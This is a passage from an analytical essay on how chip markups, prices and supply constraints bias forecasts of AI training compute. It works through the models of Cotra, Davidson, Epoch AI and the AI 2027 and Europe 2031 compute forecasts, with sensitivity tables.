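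Suppose cumulative research spending grew by 20% a year and price-performance by 30%. The estimated r is then 1.44. If markups rose by 4.6% a year, as Nvidia's company-wide margins since the late 2010s suggest, cost-performance grew by 36% a year and the true r is 1.69. If markups fell by the same percentage, the true r is about 1.19.

The error grows with the number of research doublings rather than with time. Four doublings improve hardware 54-fold with an r of 1.44, but 107-fold with an r of 1.69. If research grows 20% a year, four doublings take about fifteen years. If AI did enough research to fit them into five years, the forecast would be off by a factor of two by then. A simple time trend with the same bias would be off by only 25% over the same five years.

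Margins and research spending also tend to rise together, because chip companies pay for research out of their margins. In a boom, wide margins keep prices high while research budgets grow, so research can look less productive than it is. When competition later forces prices down, the same research can look more productive.

### The cost of a training run

Forecasters also run the budget calculation in reverse, to work out what a known amount of computation cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) does this for 124 AI systems released between 2009 and 2022, using

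hardware cost = training computation / (price-performance × utilisation × lifetime).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, and lifetime is how long the developer keeps the chip. The study sets utilisation at 35% and lifetime at two years.

The estimated cost of a training run depends on which price the researcher uses. Suppose a run uses up $100 million of hardware at purchase prices. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates from cloud rents were about twice as high, which would put this run at about $200 million. If the chips sold for 5.8 times their production cost, as the B200 does, the same hardware cost only about $17 million to make. The highest estimate for the same run is almost twelve times the lowest.

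Epoch AI used purchase prices. It treated cloud rents as an upper bound because they include the cloud company's profit, and suggested that future researchers subtract Nvidia's margin to get a lower bound. A developer that rents chips pays close to the upper bound. The lower bound is closer to what the run would cost a company that made its own chips, but it leaves out design costs.

Growth rates are less sensitive to this choice. The study estimates that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56. An annual markup increase of 4.6% adds 0.02 orders of magnitude a year, much less than the width of that interval. For the largest systems since 2015, costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, so the same increase would account for a tenth of the growth.

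### Forecasts that count chips

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, mostly avoids prices. He started from the capacity of the factories that package chips and make their memory, because he expected it to limit production. He assumed that this capacity would double each year but that chips would also become harder to make, so production, measured by total chip area, would grow about 1.65-fold a year. Performance per unit of area would grow 1.35-fold a year, so the amount of new computation would grow about 2.2-fold a year. The leading AI company's share of the world's computation would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own computation would grow about 3.4-fold.

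Dean needs price-performance only to work out what this would cost. If the company's computation grows 3.4-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, its spending has to grow 2.4-fold. An error in price-performance would change the projected spending but not the projected number of chips.

The dollar figures still contain an assumption about margins. Dean expects the total cost of owning one H100's worth of performance to fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, a factor of 2.7. He expects the average performance per area of silicon to rise by the same factor. An H100-sized area of silicon, together with the equipment around it, would therefore cost $36,000 in both years. That would require manufacturing costs, profit margins and datacenter costs to all stay constant, or changes in them to offset one another.

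Later chip counts can test such a forecast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of just over 15 million H100s' worth of chips in January 2026, compared with Dean's projection of 18 million for 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Dean had put it at 8.5 million. He overestimated the starting point and underestimated the growth, and these errors partly offset each other, so his projection was closer than either assumption. The coverage may also differ, because Epoch AI counts the chips of five companies.

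The *Compute Forecast* (2026) for the Europe 2031 scenario builds on the AI 2027 work but measures computation by the electrical power of datacenters. It projects about 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031, compared with an earlier AI 2027 estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030. Annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because the industry can't get enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. As a check, the forecast assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. Half of their capacity could produce AI chips that use 390 to 430 gigawatts.

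The table shows where a price enters each of these forecasts.

| Forecast | Use of a price | What a change in markups distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Converts training budgets into computation | The date when a developer can afford enough computation |
| Davidson | Measures the results of hardware research | The strength of the feedback loop |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Converts past computation into dollars | The estimated cost of training runs |
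| Dean | Converts projected chips into dollars | Projected spending, but not the number of chips |
| Europe 2031 | None | Nothing directly |

### When a price is the right number

Replacing prices with production costs would make forecasts of what someone can afford now less accurate. If a developer spends $10 billion on B200s this year at $37,000 each, it gets about 270,000 chips. A forecaster who divided that budget by the $6,400 production cost would expect 1.6 million.

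Prices mislead when forecasters extrapolate them or treat them as evidence of technical progress, as in estimates of algorithmic progress based on token prices.

Comparisons with companies that design their own chips can also go wrong. Dean estimates that Google, thanks to its TPUs, spent only about $22,000 on AI servers in 2024 for each H100's worth of performance it added, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent between $36,000 and $39,000. At those prices, Google could have added the performance of about 900,000 H100s for $20 billion, and Microsoft about 510,000. A forecaster who applied one average price to every company would therefore underestimate Google's computation. Much of the difference in price is Nvidia's margin, so these figures don't show that Google's engineers were almost twice as good.

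The gap can also change quickly. Dean expected that in 2025 Microsoft would spend less for one H100's worth of performance, $23,000, and that Google's spending would fall to $20,000. Microsoft would get 70% more performance per dollar in a single year, and Google 10% more. A growth rate estimated from one company's purchases may not apply to its competitors.

### How much the growth rate matters

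How far an error in price-performance changes a forecast depends on how fast spending grows. If spending multiplies by s each year and price-performance by p, the time needed for a 1,000-fold increase in yearly computation is

t = ln 1,000 / (ln s + ln p).

The older trend in launch prices gives a p of about 1.3. Del Sozzo and colleagues find about 1.4 for Nvidia's datacenter chips, and Epoch AI's spending-weighted series gives about 1.5.

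| Spending | p = 1.3 | p = 1.4 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 7.2 years | 6.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles for four years, then stays flat | 15.8 years | 12.3 years | 10.2 years |
| Stays flat | 26 years | 21 years | 17 years |

The choice between 1.3 and 1.5 changes the date by less than a year when spending doubles every year, but by nine years when spending is flat, because all of the growth then comes from price-performance. The middle row is the more realistic case for a long forecast, because no company can double its budget indefinitely. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP also keeps spending from doubling indefinitely.

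Even when spending grows quickly, the value of p makes a large difference to the budget required. Starting from $1 billion a year, a developer whose spending doubles annually would reach its goal at a yearly budget of about $150 billion if p is 1.3, but about $78 billion if p is 1.5. A company that could raise only $100 billion a year would therefore reach the goal in the second case but not the first.

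The gap between 1.3 and 1.5 reflects different chips, dates and performance measures as well as margins, so the effect of margins alone is smaller. Suppose a forecaster measures growth of 50% a year during a period when falling markups added 10% a year. Once markups stop falling, growth drops to about 36%. The 1,000-fold increase then takes 6.9 years instead of 6.3 if spending doubles every year, and 22 years instead of 17 if spending stays flat.

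A longer window reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per inflation-adjusted dollar of the P100 from 2016, which is again growth of about 50% a year over nine years. If Nvidia's markup doubled over that time, cost-performance grew by about 61% a year. If the P100 already had today's markup, cost-performance also grew by about 50% a year.

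### What happens when supply can't keep up

In the budget formula, the price doesn't depend on spending. That works for a small developer, which can double its order without affecting the price. But when every large company doubles its orders at once and factories can't expand quickly, the price rises and the extra money buys fewer chips than the formula predicts.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly production responds to price. If a 1% price increase leads manufacturers to produce η% more, then

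computation ∝ spending^(η / (1 + η)).

The table shows what happens when total spending doubles and chip technology stays the same.

| Extra output for a 1% price increase (η) | Computation bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.5% | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1% | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 4% | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| No limit on output | 2.0-fold | 1.0-fold |

Over a few months η is close to zero, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Over a decade it could be large.

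Dean's production figures show how far the two approaches can diverge. Suppose the whole industry's spending doubles every year for three years and a forecaster expects price-performance to grow by 40% a year. The budget formula gives 22-fold growth in yearly purchases of computation over the three years. If factories can increase the supply of new computation only 2.2-fold a year, purchases grow 11-fold, half the forecast. Price-performance then grows by only 11% a year, even if engineers improve the chips as quickly as expected. The extra money goes to companies in the supply chain as higher margins or pays for more expensive ways of expanding output.

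The gap could widen after 2027, when Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. With performance per area still growing 1.35-fold a year, the supply of new computation would grow about 1.7-fold a year. If spending continued to double each year, price-performance would fall by about 16% a year.

The 2026 shortage partly illustrates this. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools earn their users 5 to 10 times what they cost, so chip rents could rise much further before demand falls. It also describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which pushes prices up further. Its predictions deserve some caution, since rents for the newest chips fell later that year.

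When supply is fixed, one buyer's extra spending mostly takes chips from another. Europe 2031 explicitly assumes this in its alternative scenario, where Europe raises its share of the world's computation from 5% to 15% but the worldwide total doesn't change, because chip makers are already producing close to their maximum. About 9 percentage points of the increase come from the United States. A budget-based forecast for Europe alone would leave out the American loss, and separate budget-based forecasts for every region could add up to more chips than the factories can make.

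The error reverses when spending slows. Factories ordered during the boom start production, supply catches up, and margins shrink, as happened with solar panels after 2010 and memory chips in the late 1990s. Suppose spending stops growing and the industry's overall markup halves over two years, while engineering still improves price-performance by 40% a year. Computation then doubles in each of those years, but a forecaster who assumed constant margins would expect only 40% growth. Once the markup stops falling, growth drops to 40%. Budget-based forecasts can therefore overstate computation during a boom and understate it just afterwards.

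### Three remedies and what they require

The most direct remedy is to forecast cost-performance and the markup separately, then divide the first by the second to get price-performance. This keeps a temporary change in margins out of the long-term trend. It requires production cost estimates for several generations of chips, but detailed estimates exist mainly for recent ones. A forecaster also has to decide how far up the supply chain to separate costs from profits, because Nvidia's costs include the profits of memory makers.

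If the forecast uses random simulations, the markup shouldn't vary independently of spending, because high spending makes shortages and wide margins more likely. A simulation that often combines record budgets with sharply falling margins will overstate the chance of enormous amounts of computation.

A simpler approach is to keep the price trend and add scenarios in which margins return to a more normal level. The forecaster then has to choose that level, a date, and a reason for the change, such as a strong competitor or a fall in demand. The forecaster should apply the lower margin only to the part of the cost it would change. At Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 for an H100, the chip made up about 70% of the total cost of owning one, which Dean puts at $40,000. If the chip's price fell 2.2-fold, as a B200's would if Nvidia's margin dropped from 82% to 60%, the total cost would fall only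 1.6-fold.

This fall happens once, so its importance depends on the length of the forecast. Over three years, a 1.6-fold gain adds about 17% a year to growth in price-performance. With price-performance otherwise growing 40% a year, the gain brings a 1,000-fold increase in computation forward by about half a year if spending doubles annually, and by 1.4 years if spending is flat. A careful forecaster would also include a scenario in which margins rise, since shortages can last several years.

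Forecasters who count chips can make their central projection without prices, but they need detailed knowledge of wafers, packaging, memory and electricity. Even well-informed ones can misjudge which of these will run short. In April 2025 Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production within three years. About a year later, SemiAnalysis reported that wafers were already scarce for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Dean had expected Nvidia's next generation of chips to use.

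The choice of unit also affects forecasts. Europe 2031's forecast puts China's share of the world's AI computation at 11.5% by power use but only about 5% by performance, because Chinese chips are less energy-efficient. A forecaster needs a trend in performance per watt to convert gigawatts into calculations.

Chip counts also don't show who will get the chips or whether anyone will pay for them. Dean has to assume that the leading company's share will grow 1.5-fold a year. That share depends on the company's budget compared with everyone else's. He also projects $1 trillion of spending on AI datacenters in 2027. If investors won't provide that much, manufacturers will cut prices or leave some capacity unused.

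The budget method and the chip count are most useful together. For the industry as a whole, growth in spending times growth in price-performance must equal growth in chip production times growth in performance per chip. If a forecaster's two estimates disagree, either an assumption is wrong or margins and other costs must change to make up the difference.

### Larger uncertainties in algorithms and spending

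This error may well matter little. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were both fairly close on spending and on computation per dollar. But they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when later estimates from Epoch AI suggested 200%.

The retrospective combines hardware and algorithms into one measure, effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by the later estimates it grew 10.7-fold, about three times as much. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of that gap, or roughly three quarters on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from longer training runs and smaller errors in spending and prices. By comparison, a markup that changed by 5% a year would contribute a factor of only 1.05. John Crox, who wrote a detailed assessment of Davidson's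 model in 2025, ran the model with Epoch AI's numbers and got human-level AI in 2030, compared with 2043 in Davidson's version.

The amount of computation that transformative AI (TAI) requires is even less certain. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. A fall in Nvidia's markup from 5 to 2.5 would increase the available computation by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

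Spending also matters more than prices in Hadshar's comparison. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. The largest cause is that they expected spending on the biggest training runs to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 in Cotra's model. The second main cause is that they expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. Computation per dollar would then grow 18% a year instead of 32%, a larger gap than the one between 1.3 and 1.4 in the sensitivity table. Hadshar attributes the difference in price forecasts to different expectations about chip design and new technology, not to margins.

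The good record of price forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. A price forecast can be right because the forecaster was right about both engineering and margins, or because errors about the two cancelled out. Cotra also had to revise her starting level within two years, partly because she had used the price paid by the wrong group of buyers. And the record comes from years when budgets grew fast, so it is little help in judging forecasts for a period of flat spending, when hardware prices would matter much more.

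Uncertainty about spending is also linked to uncertainty about prices, because higher spending can raise prices. Suppose the industry's budget triples in a year instead of doubling. At a fixed price, the larger budget buys 50% more computation than doubling would. If a 1% price increase brings only 1% more output, it buys 22% more, and if output can't grow at all, it buys nothing extra. When chips are scarce, a forecaster who holds the price fixed will overstate how much computation depends on AI budgets and understate how much it depends on what factories can produce.
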